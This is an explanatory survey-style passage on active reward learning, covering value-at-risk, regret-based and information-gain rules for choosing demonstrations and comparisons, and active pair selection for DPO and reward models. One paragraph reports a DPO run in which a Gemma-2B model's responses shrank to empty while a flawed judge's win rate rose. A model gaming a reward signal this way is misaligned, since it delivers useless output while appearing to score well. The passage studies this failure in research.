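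ActiveVaR can also choose where the robot should start a trajectory for a person to critique. Its choices reduced the loss less per critique than ARC's did, but it took 0.01 seconds to make each choice, while ARC took 866 seconds (more than 14 minutes). A person working with the robot would probably rather critique a few more trajectories than wait that long for each one.

For the highway simulation, the researchers drove the car themselves with a keyboard. They had no true reward function to compare against, so they could show that the learner's questions shifted toward rare states and corner cases, but not whether the answers improved its driving.

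Brown and colleagues did measure errors in a table-setting task. The robot had to learn where to put a vase on a table with four other objects, or a spoon on a table with a bowl and other distracting items. The reward for a position x was

R(x) = Σ wᵢ exp(−‖x − cᵢ‖² / σᵢ²)

Each term is a bump centered on an object or a fixed point on the table, and the learner had to find the weights wᵢ. The fixed points were needed because a person might want the vase in the center of the table, wherever the other objects are.

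The robot generated 50 arrangements by moving one object at a time. For each arrangement, it measured the distance between the position it would choose and the best position under each sampled reward function. It then asked for a demonstration in the arrangement where the 95th percentile of these distances was largest. A user can set the stopping threshold as a distance on the table.

In 100 simulated trials, this produced smaller placement errors than random arrangements. On average, the highest estimated value at risk was above the actual worst error, and it came closer to that error as demonstrations accumulated. It is therefore a plausible safety check, but only for this kind of reward, because the synthetic people's preferences came from the same family of functions that the learner was considering.

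### A loss that comes from a later decision

A state can have a high value at risk because of a mistake the robot might make several moves later. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with two states, each offering two actions. In the first state, one action has a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. There, one action has a reward of 10 and the other −10, and either action ends the run. The learner knows these numbers but not which action has which reward. The robot is equally likely to start in either state, and the discount factor is 0.9.

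A robot that starts in the first state and makes both choices wrong gets −2 − 9 = −11 instead of 11, a loss of 22. The chance of this is 25%, so the value at risk from the first state is 22 at the 90% or 95% level. The most the robot can lose from the second state is 20. ActiveVaR therefore selects the first state for a demonstration, although most of the possible loss from there comes from the choice in the second.

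| | Ask in the first state | Ask in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 22 | 20 |
| Possible loss from this decision alone | 4 | 20 |
| Information from one reliable action | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected regret after one reliable action | 9.5 | 1 |
| Information from a reliable trajectory | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected regret after a reliable trajectory | 0 | 1 |

Expected regret before any question is 10.5, the average of 11 from the first state and 10 from the second. (Bajgar and colleagues print this figure as 6 + 10γ, but their formula gives 6 + 5γ. They also print the values at risk as 11 and 10, which are half the largest possible losses, though halving them doesn't change their order.) One demonstrated action in the first state lowers expected regret by only 1, while one in the second lowers it by 9.5. The two questions have equal information gain, because a reliable answer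 to either one settles which of two equally likely possibilities is true.

If the person provides a full trajectory, though, it is better to start in the first state, because the person chooses there and again in the second state, which settles both unknowns. ActiveVaR's choice of the first state is therefore right for trajectories but wrong for the single actions it was designed to request. That choice also depends on the discount factor. Below 0.8, the possible loss from the first state is less than 20, and ActiveVaR would choose the second state instead.

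Bajgar and colleagues still consider ActiveVaR a strong method and suggest it could avoid this mistake by measuring the loss from each decision separately.

### Information about whether each action is good enough

The immediate regret of the robot's planned action in a state s is

R\*(s) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π(s))

An action's immediate regret is the loss from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. In the two-state example, a wrong choice has an immediate regret of 4 in the first state and 20 in the second.

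Bajgar and colleagues reject value of information for trajectories because it would take too much computation. The learner would have to plan again for every trajectory the person might produce.

Measuring information about regret takes less computation, but treating regret as a single total can make the learner miss useful questions. Suppose one action has a known return of 0, and two others have returns of 50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which is which. It takes the action that returns 0, since each of the others has an expected return of −25. It then knows its regret is 50, so a question can't give it any information about total regret. A learner seeking that information would never ask, even though one answer could raise its return from 0 to 50.

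They solve this by comparing the planned action with each alternative a:

R\*(s, a) = max{0, Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, π(s))}

In the example, the regret relative to each risky action is either 50 or 0, and the learner doesn't know which, so it has a reason to ask. They then sort each of these regrets into one of three categories:

- **Correct:** the alternative is no better than the planned action.
- **Approximately correct:** the alternative is better by less than ε(1 − γ).
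- **Not correct:** the alternative is better by at least ε(1 − γ).

Here ε is the total regret the user can tolerate. The acquisition function, PAC-EIG (probably approximately correct expected information gain), is the information gain about these categories across all states and actions. The learner estimates it by simulating trajectories, as it does for information gain about the reward, but groups sampled Q-values that fall into the same categories.

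By its definition, PAC-EIG scores both states in the two-state example equally for a reliable person, although Bajgar and colleagues expect it to pick the second if ε is large enough. However large ε is, the learner still distinguishes "correct" from "approximately correct", so an answer in the first state yields 1 bit, as it does in the second. Merging those two categories would make PAC-EIG prefer the second state if the tolerance for each decision were between 4 and 20, but Bajgar and colleagues' proof needs all three categories. PAC-EIG would also prefer the second state if the person were unreliable. With β at 0.5, a person chooses wrongly 12% of the time in the first state and almost never in the second, so one action yields 0.47 bits in the first and nearly 1 bit in the second.

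PAC-EIG treats every state as equally important, even one the robot will rarely visit. A second version weights each immediate regret by the state's discounted occupancy:

ν(s) = Σ γᵗ P(the robot is in s at time t)

The total regret of a policy is the sum of ν(s)R\*(s) over all states, so the weight ν(s) reflects how much the decision in each state contributes to the total. A state the robot never reaches has a weight of zero, so asking which action to take there has no value in itself.

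For users who want to learn the reward function, Bajgar and colleagues offer Reward-EIG, the information gain about the reward from a trajectory.

### The bound on the number of questions

Bajgar and colleagues prove that a learner using PAC-EIG will reach a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and they bound the expected number of questions. The proof has three steps:

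1. **A large loss requires a bad decision somewhere.** If no decision loses more than Δ, the total loss is at most Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, a policy that loses 1 in total must therefore lose at least 0.1 through a decision in some state. If no policy yet meets the standard, there is a state where the planned action has at least a δ/|S| chance of losing (1 − γ)ε or more.
2. **An answer in that state is informative.** While it is learning, the learner plans to take the action most likely to be best, so that action has at least a 1/|A| chance of being best. If it is best, a Boltzmann-rational person picks it at least as often as any alternative. If an alternative is better by (1 − γ)ε, the person picks the alternative at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often. The two possibilities predict different answers, so asking must provide some minimum amount of information.
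3. **The learner has a finite amount to find out.** There are |S||A|(|A| − 1) comparisons to sort into three categories, which limits the initial uncertainty to ln 3 times that number. Dividing this by the minimum information per question gives the bound.

Measured with natural logarithms, the minimum information from the best question is

g = δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / [4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|]

and the expected number of questions is at most

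N = 4 ln 3 · |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / [δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²]

For a board with 64 states, four actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, g is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and N is about 3 × 10¹⁰. A person answering one question per second would need about 900 years. Doubling the number of states quadruples the bound, and halving a small tolerance has roughly the same effect.

The learner needed only tens of questions in the experiments. On a 10-by-10 board, the occupancy-weighted version reached the standard for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 by the 50th question, while the formula for plain PAC-EIG gives about 9 × 10¹² questions for the same settings. The proof assumes the worst case at every step, with the chance of a bad decision spread evenly over all the states and each answer providing only the minimum information. A real answer usually gives information about several states at once.

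Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight. Its main use is to show that the learner can't keep asking about an uninformative state forever, as it can with action entropy. They describe it as the first such guarantee for active IRL with noisy demonstrations. Melo and Lopes had already proved a bound that allows for mistakes, but it assumes a finite list of candidates and concerns identifying the right one. The newer bound applies to any prior over rewards and limits the regret of the resulting policy.

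### Where the two goals diverge

The gridworld experiments compared these rules over 150 questions on 16 random versions of each board. The robot could move in four directions or stay put, and took a random action 10% of the time.

On the 6-by-6 jail board, the learner had to find the penalties for mud, water and lava. In the published example, Bajgar and colleagues set the true rewards at −20, −30 and −50, while the learner's prior allowed anything from −100 to 0. With full trajectories, both information-based rules led to an optimal policy within 10 questions on all 16 versions, and they left the learner similarly uncertain about the rewards. With only three unknown numbers, learning the reward and learning how to act took much the same questions.

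On the 10-by-10 boards, each of the 100 states had its own unknown reward, and the robot always started in one of two states. The person answered with single actions and was fairly reliable (β = 4). The occupancy-weighted version of PAC-EIG reached zero regret by question 50, while Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR had higher regret. Plain PAC-EIG, which asks about whether an action is good enough but doesn't weight states by occupancy, did about as well as those two, so the improvement came from favoring questions about states that the robot would visit.

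On 8-by-8 boards, the robot could start anywhere and the person was less reliable (β = 2). Both information-based rules beat policy entropy, action entropy and random questions on regret and on uncertainty about the reward. The two performed about equally well on both measures, and ActiveVaR roughly matched them. When the robot might start in any state, most of the reward function is relevant to its policy, so learning more about the reward usually also improves the policy.

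As with the detours, considering the robot's decisions helped only when the learner knew which part of the environment the robot would use. ActiveVaR's results also suggest that a simple rule can compete with more elaborate ones when the learner asks for single actions.

Choosing the question took less than 0.03 seconds under every rule in these experiments. Sampling the posterior took from five seconds on the jail board to about five minutes on the 10-by-10 boards, and the learner had to repeat this after every answer.

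### Continuous states

That sampling becomes impractical for a robot whose state consists of positions, speeds and angles. Q-based Variational IRL (Bajgar et al., 2026) instead trains a neural network to approximate the posterior over Q-values.

For each state and action, the network outputs an average Q-value, a standard deviation and an embedding (a short list of numbers that represents the pair). Pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values, so a demonstration in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. The learner can therefore use a demonstration even if it never encounters exactly the same state again. The training objective favors accurate predictions of the person's actions and penalizes moving the implied rewards too far from the prior.

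Calculating those rewards requires the value of the best next action, which is the maximum of several uncertain Q-values. The maximum of normally distributed quantities is not normally distributed. The method therefore combines the actions one at a time and uses Charles Clark's 1961 formulas to replace each intermediate maximum with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

An active learner uses these uncertainty estimates to choose where to ask, so they need to be accurate. On 100 random 8-by-8 boards, the 90% intervals from Q-based Variational IRL contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. When Bajgar and colleagues used each method to choose up to 30 starting states with Reward-EIG, AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 questions, while Q-based Variational IRL almost matched a slower method that samples from the true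 posterior.

Bajgar and colleagues then tested active learning in Lunar Lander, where eight numbers describe the spacecraft's position, motion, angle and contact with the ground, and the pilot has four actions. The learner began with one complete expert trajectory. It then chose further starting states from a set of 100, and the expert demonstrated 10 moves from each state it chose. Over 10 runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did substantially better than choosing starting states at random. They did not test PAC-EIG there, and its proof covers only finite sets of states and actions.

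The learner used the correct value of β in these tests. In separate gridworld experiments with the wrong value, slightly underestimating the expert's reliability was generally less harmful than overestimating it. With very few demonstrations, a deliberate underestimate gave the best results, because it kept the learner from inferring too much from each move.

The Lunar Lander expert was a trained program that could resume flying from any of the 100 states, which a human pilot might find harder. Those states came from the expert's own flights, so the learner could choose the most useful of them but couldn't ask what to do in a spin that the expert would never have entered.

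## Choosing which trajectories to have compared

A demonstration can reveal a series of choices, but a comparison has only two possible answers. The expected information gain from a comparison can't exceed the learner's uncertainty about the answer, which is at most one bit. The learner therefore needs about 20 comparisons to single out one reward function from a million, even if the person never makes a mistake and each answer rules out half the remaining candidates.

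Many comparisons yield far less than one bit of information. If the learner assigns a 95% probability to the person preferring one trajectory, the answer provides at most 0.29 bits on average. 1,000 recorded trajectories form 499,500 pairs, so the learner needs a rule for finding those worth a person's time.

### Volume removal

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) proposed choosing pairs by volume removal, which became a popular rule in robotics. They had in mind tasks that people find hard to demonstrate, such as an aggressive driving maneuver or the motion of an arm with many joints. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and the learner must find the weights w.

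If the person makes no mistakes, each comparison cuts the space of possible weights along a plane, and the answer shows which side the true weights are on. The best pair cuts the remaining region in half.

An answer from an unreliable person doesn't eliminate either side completely. The learner multiplies the probability of each w by the probability of the person's answer under that w, as in Bayes' theorem, but it doesn't rescale the results. Their total falls from 1 to P(y), the probability the learner had given to the answer y. The difference, 1 − P(y), is the volume removed. Its expected value is

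Volume removed = Σ P(y)(1 − P(y)) = 1 − Σ P(y)²

On the six-square board, a learner that gives even odds to the two views of mud and sets β to 0.5 assigns probability 0.55 to the owner preferring the dry route. Comparing the two routes removes an expected volume of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.495, where the maximum for any pair is 0.5.

Sadigh and colleagues' learner synthesizes new trajectories, so it doesn't have to choose from a list of recordings. The trajectories obey the dynamics of the car, in traffic with other moving vehicles, and the learner searches for a pair that removes as much volume as possible. In a simulated driving task, it approached the true reward faster than learners that chose questions without this rule or didn't synthesize their own trajectories. They also proved a bound on the number of questions it needs and tried the method with real people.

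### Identical trajectories get the highest score

Volume removal depends only on how well the learner can predict the answer. With two options, it ranks pairs in the same order as predictive entropy, so it has the same weakness as the action-entropy rule that kept asking for demonstrations from the jail. If the learner shows the same trajectory twice, the person picks each copy half the time, regardless of their preferences. The volume removed is then 0.5, the maximum, even though the learner gains no information from the answer.

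Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that this happens for any number of options. K identical trajectories score 1 − 1/K, and no other set of K trajectories can score higher. Volume removal works in practice, they argue, because the score has many local maxima and the search usually stops at one of them before it reaches the global maximum, where the question is useless.

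Pairs that are almost identical cause a similar problem. In their example, a household robot needs to know how fast to reach for a plate. The person's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 meters per second. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 would split the possibilities exactly in half, but nobody can see the difference. The table below gives numbers for this example, assuming that the person loses one unit of reward for each meter per second away from their preferred speed and that β is 1.

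| Speeds compared (m/s) | Chance that the person picks the speed closer to their preference | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | No difference to detect | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 55% | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 2.5 and 7.5 | 93% | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Volume removal can't distinguish the three questions, although the last one teaches the learner about 100 times as much as the second. Bıyık and colleagues therefore replace volume removal with the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the learner's. Under this score, two identical trajectories are the worst possible question instead of the best. The learner estimates the score from M sampled sets of weights:

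IG ≈ (1/M) Σ_y Σ_w P(y | w) log₂ [M P(y | w) / Σ_w′ P(y | w′)]

This rule takes about as much computation as volume removal because both scores use the same probabilities. It also favors easy questions without a separate term for easiness, because it subtracts the person's uncertainty.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on an abstract control problem, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot that reaches for things among obstacles. Mutual information sped up learning across the simulated tasks, and its questions were particularly easy at the start. People who answered questions from both rules, in simulation and about the real Fetch robot, also said the mutual information questions were easier.

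The learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. The designer assigns each question a penalty, which might reflect the time it takes to answer or its similarity to earlier questions. The learner subtracts this penalty from the question's information gain and stops when the result is negative for every question. The designer still has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of someone's time.

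They also prove that a greedy learner gets within a fraction ε of the best possible information if it asks log(1/ε) times as many questions. But the proof assumes that each new question adds less information than it would have added earlier, which isn't guaranteed once the learner adapts to each answer.

### Comparing the trajectories that would cost most to confuse

Mutual information solves the problem of useless pairs, but it still measures what the learner finds out about the weights, and many different weights can lead to the same behavior. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random sets of weights for the driving simulator. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, while the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values.

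They choose pairs by the mistakes the robot could make. Their model uses costs instead of rewards, so the best path is the one with the lowest cost. Suppose ξ₁ is the best path for the weights w₁, and ξ₂ is the best path for w₂. The score of the pair is

P(w₁) P(w₂) [c(ξ₁, w₂) / c(ξ₂, w₂) + c(ξ₂, w₁) / c(ξ₁, w₁)]

where c(ξ, w) is the cost of a path under the weights w. Each ratio shows how much more the person would pay if the robot followed one set of weights when the other was true. The two probabilities keep the learner from asking about weights that earlier answers have made unlikely.

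The method goes through these steps:

1. Draw a sample of possible weights and find the best path for each.
2. Score every pair of weights in the sample.
3. Show the person the two best paths for the highest-scoring pair.
4. Update the probabilities and repeat. After the last answer, follow the best path for the average weights.

In the mud problem with a detour penalty of c = 6, suppose the learner thinks the penalty for mud could be 4, 9 or 10. For mud penalties of 4 and 9, the two possible mistakes are going round when the mud penalty is 4, which gives a penalty of 6 instead of 4, and crossing when it is 9, which gives 9 instead of 6. Both ratios are 1.5, so the bracket adds up to 3. For mud penalties of 9 and 10, the robot would go round in either case, so both ratios are 1 and the bracket has its lowest possible value of 2. The learner therefore asks the person to compare crossing with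 going round, and has no reason to ask a question that would separate 9 from 10.

Like Information Directed Reward Learning and *A Generalized Acquisition Function*, the rule focuses on behavior, but it doesn't calculate how informative an answer would be. Because it uses a ratio, it can also concentrate on weights that give the best path a very small total penalty. With a detour of 14.5 and a mud penalty of 0.5, going round has 29 times the penalty of crossing, although the loss is only 14. If the best path had a penalty of 100, the same loss would give a ratio of 1.14.

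Wilde and colleagues compared their rule with Bıyık and colleagues' information gain on three tasks. They repeated each test 200 times with different simulated users, using 10 rounds of questions each time. The path error is the extra cost of the learned path, as a fraction of the lowest possible cost.

| Task | Error in the weights | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | Lower with information gain | Regret rule ahead in rounds 2 to 8, information gain slightly ahead in the last two |
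| Driving, with extra features such as acceleration | Little progress with either rule | Regret rule near zero by round 8; information gain stalled after round 6, with a median of about 0.05 |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | Equally poor with both rules | Regret rule at zero in nearly all trials after five rounds; information gain still averaged about 0.15 in round 8 |

In the first task, information gain produced more accurate weights, but the resulting driving was no better overall. In the third, a robot crossed a building with 18 areas that the user might want it to use or avoid. Neither rule produced accurate weights, but the regret rule soon led to the right path. The robot had only 5 to 32 paths to choose from on each route, so the learner could identify the best one without knowing most of the weights.

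The regret rule also produced easier questions, although it has no term for the person's uncertainty. Two paths that would cause high regret if confused usually look different to the person. In the first driving task, simulated users had a 94% chance of answering the regret rule's questions correctly, compared with 84% for information gain. The gap was smaller in the second task (96% and 92%), and both rules reached 99% in the third. No real people took part, and Wilde and colleagues name a user study as the next step.

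They then checked whether a low error in one situation predicts a low error in others. They moved the other car to five new starting positions and tested 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated users. The path error in the new situations had a correlation of 0.92 with the path error in the original one, but only 0.28 with the weight error. With the extra features, the figures were 0.80 and 0.27.

On the mobile robot task, neither error predicted performance on a new route. Each feature there describes one area of the building, so learning about the areas along one route tells the robot little about the areas along another. The driving features, such as speed and lane position, matter wherever the car is. Asking only about the best paths for the current task can therefore prepare a robot for a new situation if the same features matter in both, but not if the new situation depends on features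 that the current task left out.

### Neural reward models

All these methods need a sample of plausible reward functions. Sampling is manageable when the reward function has a handful of weights, but many applications use a neural network to compute the reward. A small network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters. A normal distribution over them needs a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries, and the matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters.

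A common alternative is to train several networks and measure uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. Training each network takes time, so researchers often use only five. Another method, dropout, trains one network and switches off random parts of it to produce varied predictions, but researchers dispute how well this variation represents uncertainty.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the number of directions in which the network can vary. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a network on a small set of labeled comparisons and records how its parameters move during training. It then finds the main directions of that movement, usually 200 of them. Every later version of the network has the form

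θ = θ\* + Az

where θ\* is the trained network, A holds the chosen directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers. The covariance matrix for z has 40,000 entries instead of 29 million.

The learner updates its beliefs about z with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Here, z takes the place of the object's position, and the person's answers are the measurements. Let μ and Σ be the current mean and covariance of z, and let p be the predicted probability that the person prefers the first trajectory. The answer y is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. In its standard form, the update is

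K = Σg / (gᵀΣg + v)

μ ← μ + K(y − p)

Σ ← Σ − K gᵀΣ

Here g measures how p changes with z, and v is the assumed noise in the answers. If the learner predicted with 90% confidence that the person would prefer the first trajectory, μ moves by 0.1 times K if they do and by −0.9 times K if they don't. The posterior is approximate because the filter treats the noise as normally distributed and the network as linear near μ.

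After each update, the learner can draw 100 values of z, turn them into 100 networks, and score pairs of trajectories by information gain. The other methods retrain on old answers to avoid forgetting them, but this learner doesn't need to.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks with simulated walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each learner had 60 questions, to which simulated people gave noisy answers. PreferenceEKF predicted new answers at least as well as the four alternatives. It was about five times as fast as training five networks, and more than 40 times as fast as a method that samples the last layer of the network. It still did well when Zhou and Biyik limited every method to five sampled networks, so its accuracy didn't come just from using more samples.

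PreferenceEKF also matched or beat the other methods when every method picked pairs at random, so part of the improvement did not come from choosing questions. Of the three scores for choosing questions, only information gain led active questioning to do at least as well as random questioning for all five ways of representing uncertainty.

Better predictions didn't lead to better behavior, however. Robots trained with the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever active method had produced the reward, and they matched or fell slightly short of robots trained with the true reward. On tasks like these, a reward learned from 60 comparisons may already be good enough that a better measure of uncertainty can add little.

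The normal distribution also has a single peak, so it can't represent two groups of people with opposite preferences. None of the methods predicted the answers of a mixed group of human annotators well. Zhou and Biyik don't know whether the approach will work for reward models as large as those used to train language models.

### Random pairs and language models

Developers train language models on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. They either fit a reward model to people's choices or use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. A single comparison still yields at most one bit of information, while the reward may depend on thousands of features. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite 4,096 features for one language model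 with 7 billion parameters. They note that many rules for choosing comparisons rely on a simplified approximation of the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how accurate this approximation is for deep networks.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. They used DPO to train four models of up to 7 billion parameters on responses that each model generated during training. Their active learner picked the prompts for which the model was least certain what to write, then picked from these the pairs of responses with the largest difference in estimated reward. Other AI models labeled the pairs.

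The win rate in the table below is how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to one from the same model before DPO. The change in accuracy is in percentage points, averaged over seven standard tests of general ability. All the figures come from training for harmlessness, with three runs per method.

| Model and judge | Random pairs: win rate | Random pairs: change in accuracy | Active selection: win rate | Active selection: change in accuracy |
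|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-5-mini | 86% | +0.1 | 79% | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 61% | +1.2 | 62% | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2B, Skywork | 74% | +0.3 | 73% | +0.2 |
| Gemma-2B, Beaver | 55% | −9.6 | 76% | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 79% | −12.4 | 97% | −0.4 |

Each cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds with active selection and nine seconds with random selection. Active selection helped most in the last two rows, where some runs with random pairs collapsed and the model lost much of its general ability. Its average win rate was also higher there, but results with random pairs varied by 20 to 32 points between runs, so three runs are too few to establish a difference.

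A model can also reach a high win rate while its responses become useless. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%. The judge was rewarding empty responses, and choosing pairs more carefully can't correct a judge's errors.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report large benefits from active selection in a different setting. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models of different sizes. A group of small networks estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the learner picked two responses for an AI judge to score. The researchers then used the finished dataset to train one model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

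| How the learner picks two responses | Gain on four tests after DPO | Gain on a test of reward models |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The pair whose comparison is most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that might each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One that might be the best and one that might be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
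| Always the same large model against the same small one, with no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Gains are relative to the starting model, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. Melikidze and colleagues consider differences below 0.008 on the first measure and 0.02 on the second too small to be meaningful.

Training on the most uncertain pairs gave worse results than training on random pairs for DPO, and about the same results for a reward model. Pairs with a large gap in quality worked well for both. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 labels to match the full original dataset.

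Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to how DPO learns. If both responses are good, comparing them gives the model little guidance on what to avoid, and the judge is more likely to pick the worse one. Comparing a strong response with a weak one gives a more reliable signal.

The last row of the table suggests that most of the benefit for DPO came from this contrast and not from tracking uncertainty. Always preferring the large model's response to the small one's did best, without asking the judge anything. But it did badly for reward models, and its advantage disappeared with two alternatives to DPO. The savings apply only to labels, because the researchers generated and scored responses from all 30 models in advance, which took more computation than collecting a fixed dataset.

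### Asking until the winner is clear

A third approach aims to predict which response people will prefer in every pair of a fixed collection. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* describes a learner that keeps a confidence interval for the difference in reward between the two responses. The learner only needs the sign of this difference, so it scores a pair by how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero:

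Remaining uncertainty = half the width of the interval − |estimated difference|

If the estimate is 2 ± 1.5, the interval is wide, but the first response is clearly better and the score is −0.5. If the estimate is 0.2 ± 0.5, either response could be better and the score is 0.3, so the learner asks about that pair. Two identical responses score zero, because the learner already knows their difference is exactly zero. The rule can therefore select close calls without the flaw of volume removal.

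The paper also proves a guarantee for a more elaborate version of the method. Earlier guarantees covered the worst case, but this one is instance-dependent, meaning that the number of labels depends on how close the actual pairs are. Its main term is

ρ\* = min over λ of max over pairs x of [xᵀH(λ)⁻¹x / (x · θ\*)²]

Here x is the difference between the features of the two responses, θ\* is the true list of weights, and λ is the share of questions that goes to each pair. H(λ) is the information those questions provide. The numerator measures the uncertainty about a pair, and the denominator is the square of the pair's true difference in reward, so halving that difference makes the pair four times as hard to settle.

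Suppose a learner has 100 pairs of trajectories to compare, and an answer about one pair gives no information about the others. The difference in reward is 1 in 99 of the pairs and 0.1 in the last. If settling each of the 99 takes n answers, settling the last takes about 100n. A learner that asks about every pair equally often needs about 10,000n answers to settle them all, while one that stops asking about each pair once it is settled needs about 199n.

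This efficiency applies to predicting every preference, but the hardest pairs may matter least for behavior. In the example, half of the 199 units go to a pair where picking the wrong response would lose only 0.1. The paper leaves open how a more accurate reward model affects the language model that developers train with it. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that no pair is exactly tied. The method also requires a bound, set in advance, on how random the least informative answers could be. It chooses questions one batch at a time, and people must then answer them all again for the final estimate to be valid.

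The simple version doesn't have these practical requirements. The researchers tested it on a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses, keeping the language model fixed and learning only the weights on its features. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted held-out choices better than five alternatives, including random selection. The researchers also used the learned reward to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two AI judges preferred its choices to those from every alternative, though some differences were within the margin of error.

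### Why the results disagree

The three projects trained different things and defined a useful pair in different ways:

| | Oh and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to choose from | From the model in training | From 30 models | Pairs in an existing dataset |
| Preferred pairs | Uncertain prompts, then large reward gaps | Large plausible gaps in quality | Pairs whose winner is still unclear |
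| Source of labels | AI judges | AI judge | Recorded human choices |
| What the labels train | A language model | A language model or a reward model | Weights on fixed features |
| Result against random pairs | No consistent gain, fewer collapses | Large gain | Better predictions |

The range of available responses probably explains much of the disagreement. Responses from a single model tend to be similar in quality, so the best pair to compare may not be much better than a random one. A collection from 30 models contains both excellent and very poor responses, and a random pair often doesn't include one of each. Oh and colleagues suggest a related reason for their result, that a model's own responses are already so relevant to its training that random pairs are informative enough.

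Their active learner also differs from most of the methods above because neither of its steps measures uncertainty about what people want. The first step measures the model's uncertainty about what to write. That uncertainty is high when a user requests a random number, but comparing two answers would reveal almost nothing about the user's preferences. The second step favors pairs for which the learner already predicts a strong preference. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this method at this scale, but it doesn't test information gain. Oh and colleagues say that other selection rules and much larger models could give different results.

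Melikidze and colleagues tested a rule based on uncertainty, which failed for DPO and roughly matched random selection for the reward model. The same split between learning the reward and improving behavior appeared with robots. Choosing comparisons with unclear winners worked better than random selection for learning the weights of a fixed set of features, a task closer to the original problem of inferring a reward.

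None of these language-model experiments asked people to compare pairs as the learner selected them. This matters most for the rule that picks pairs with similar rewards. If the rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 1, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the better response only 52.5% of the time. The dataset contained one fixed answer for each pair, so the experiment couldn't show how people would cope with a long series of such questions.

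## How people answer, and which kind of question to ask

To choose a question, a learner has to predict how the person will answer, and most of the methods above do this with the Boltzmann formula. If the formula describes the person wrongly, the learner misreads the answer and misjudges whether to ask again.

### A wrong estimate of reliability

Suppose the owner on the six-square board thinks mud is harmless, but is careless enough (β = 0.5) to move down from the start by mistake 15% of the time. A learner with even odds on the two views of mud sees one such mistake. Its conclusion depends on the β it assumes:

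| Assumed β | 0.1 | 0.5 (correct) | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that mud is bad | 60% | 86% | 99.9% |
| Information gain from asking again (bits) | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Value at risk at the start (95% level) | 3.42 | 3.42 | 0 |
| Confidence that mud is bad if the owner then moves right | 49% | 30% | 1% |

The learner that assumes β = 2 puts almost all its probability on the wrong answer. A second question could correct this, since a move right would almost completely reverse those probabilities. But the expected information gain from asking is only 0.01 bits and the learner's value at risk is zero, so it stops asking. The robot then takes the long way round and loses 3.42 on every trip.

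Underrating the owner instead leaves the learner unsure. At β = 0.1, it would need seven moves down in a row to become 95% confident that mud is bad, whereas two are enough at β = 0.5. The expected information gain from each answer is also small, so a rule that stops when the gain falls below, say, 0.05 bits would end the questioning here too. Under a rule based on value at risk, the questioning would continue.

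The learner can check β in the square below the goal, where the owner's view of mud doesn't affect the answer. An owner with β = 0.5 makes the wrong move there 13% of the time, while one with β = 2 does so about once in 2,000 moves. One mistake in ten tries would be strong evidence against β = 2.

Alternatively, the learner can treat β as another unknown. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) derive a version of information gain that averages over the plausible values of such parameters. If the learner treats the three values in the table as equally likely, one move down makes it 82% confident that mud is bad, which is close to the correct figure.

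They also let people answer "about equal". Their model assumes that a person may not notice a difference in reward smaller than some threshold δ. With δ = 1, someone comparing two equally good trajectories says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. In simulation, this option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning.

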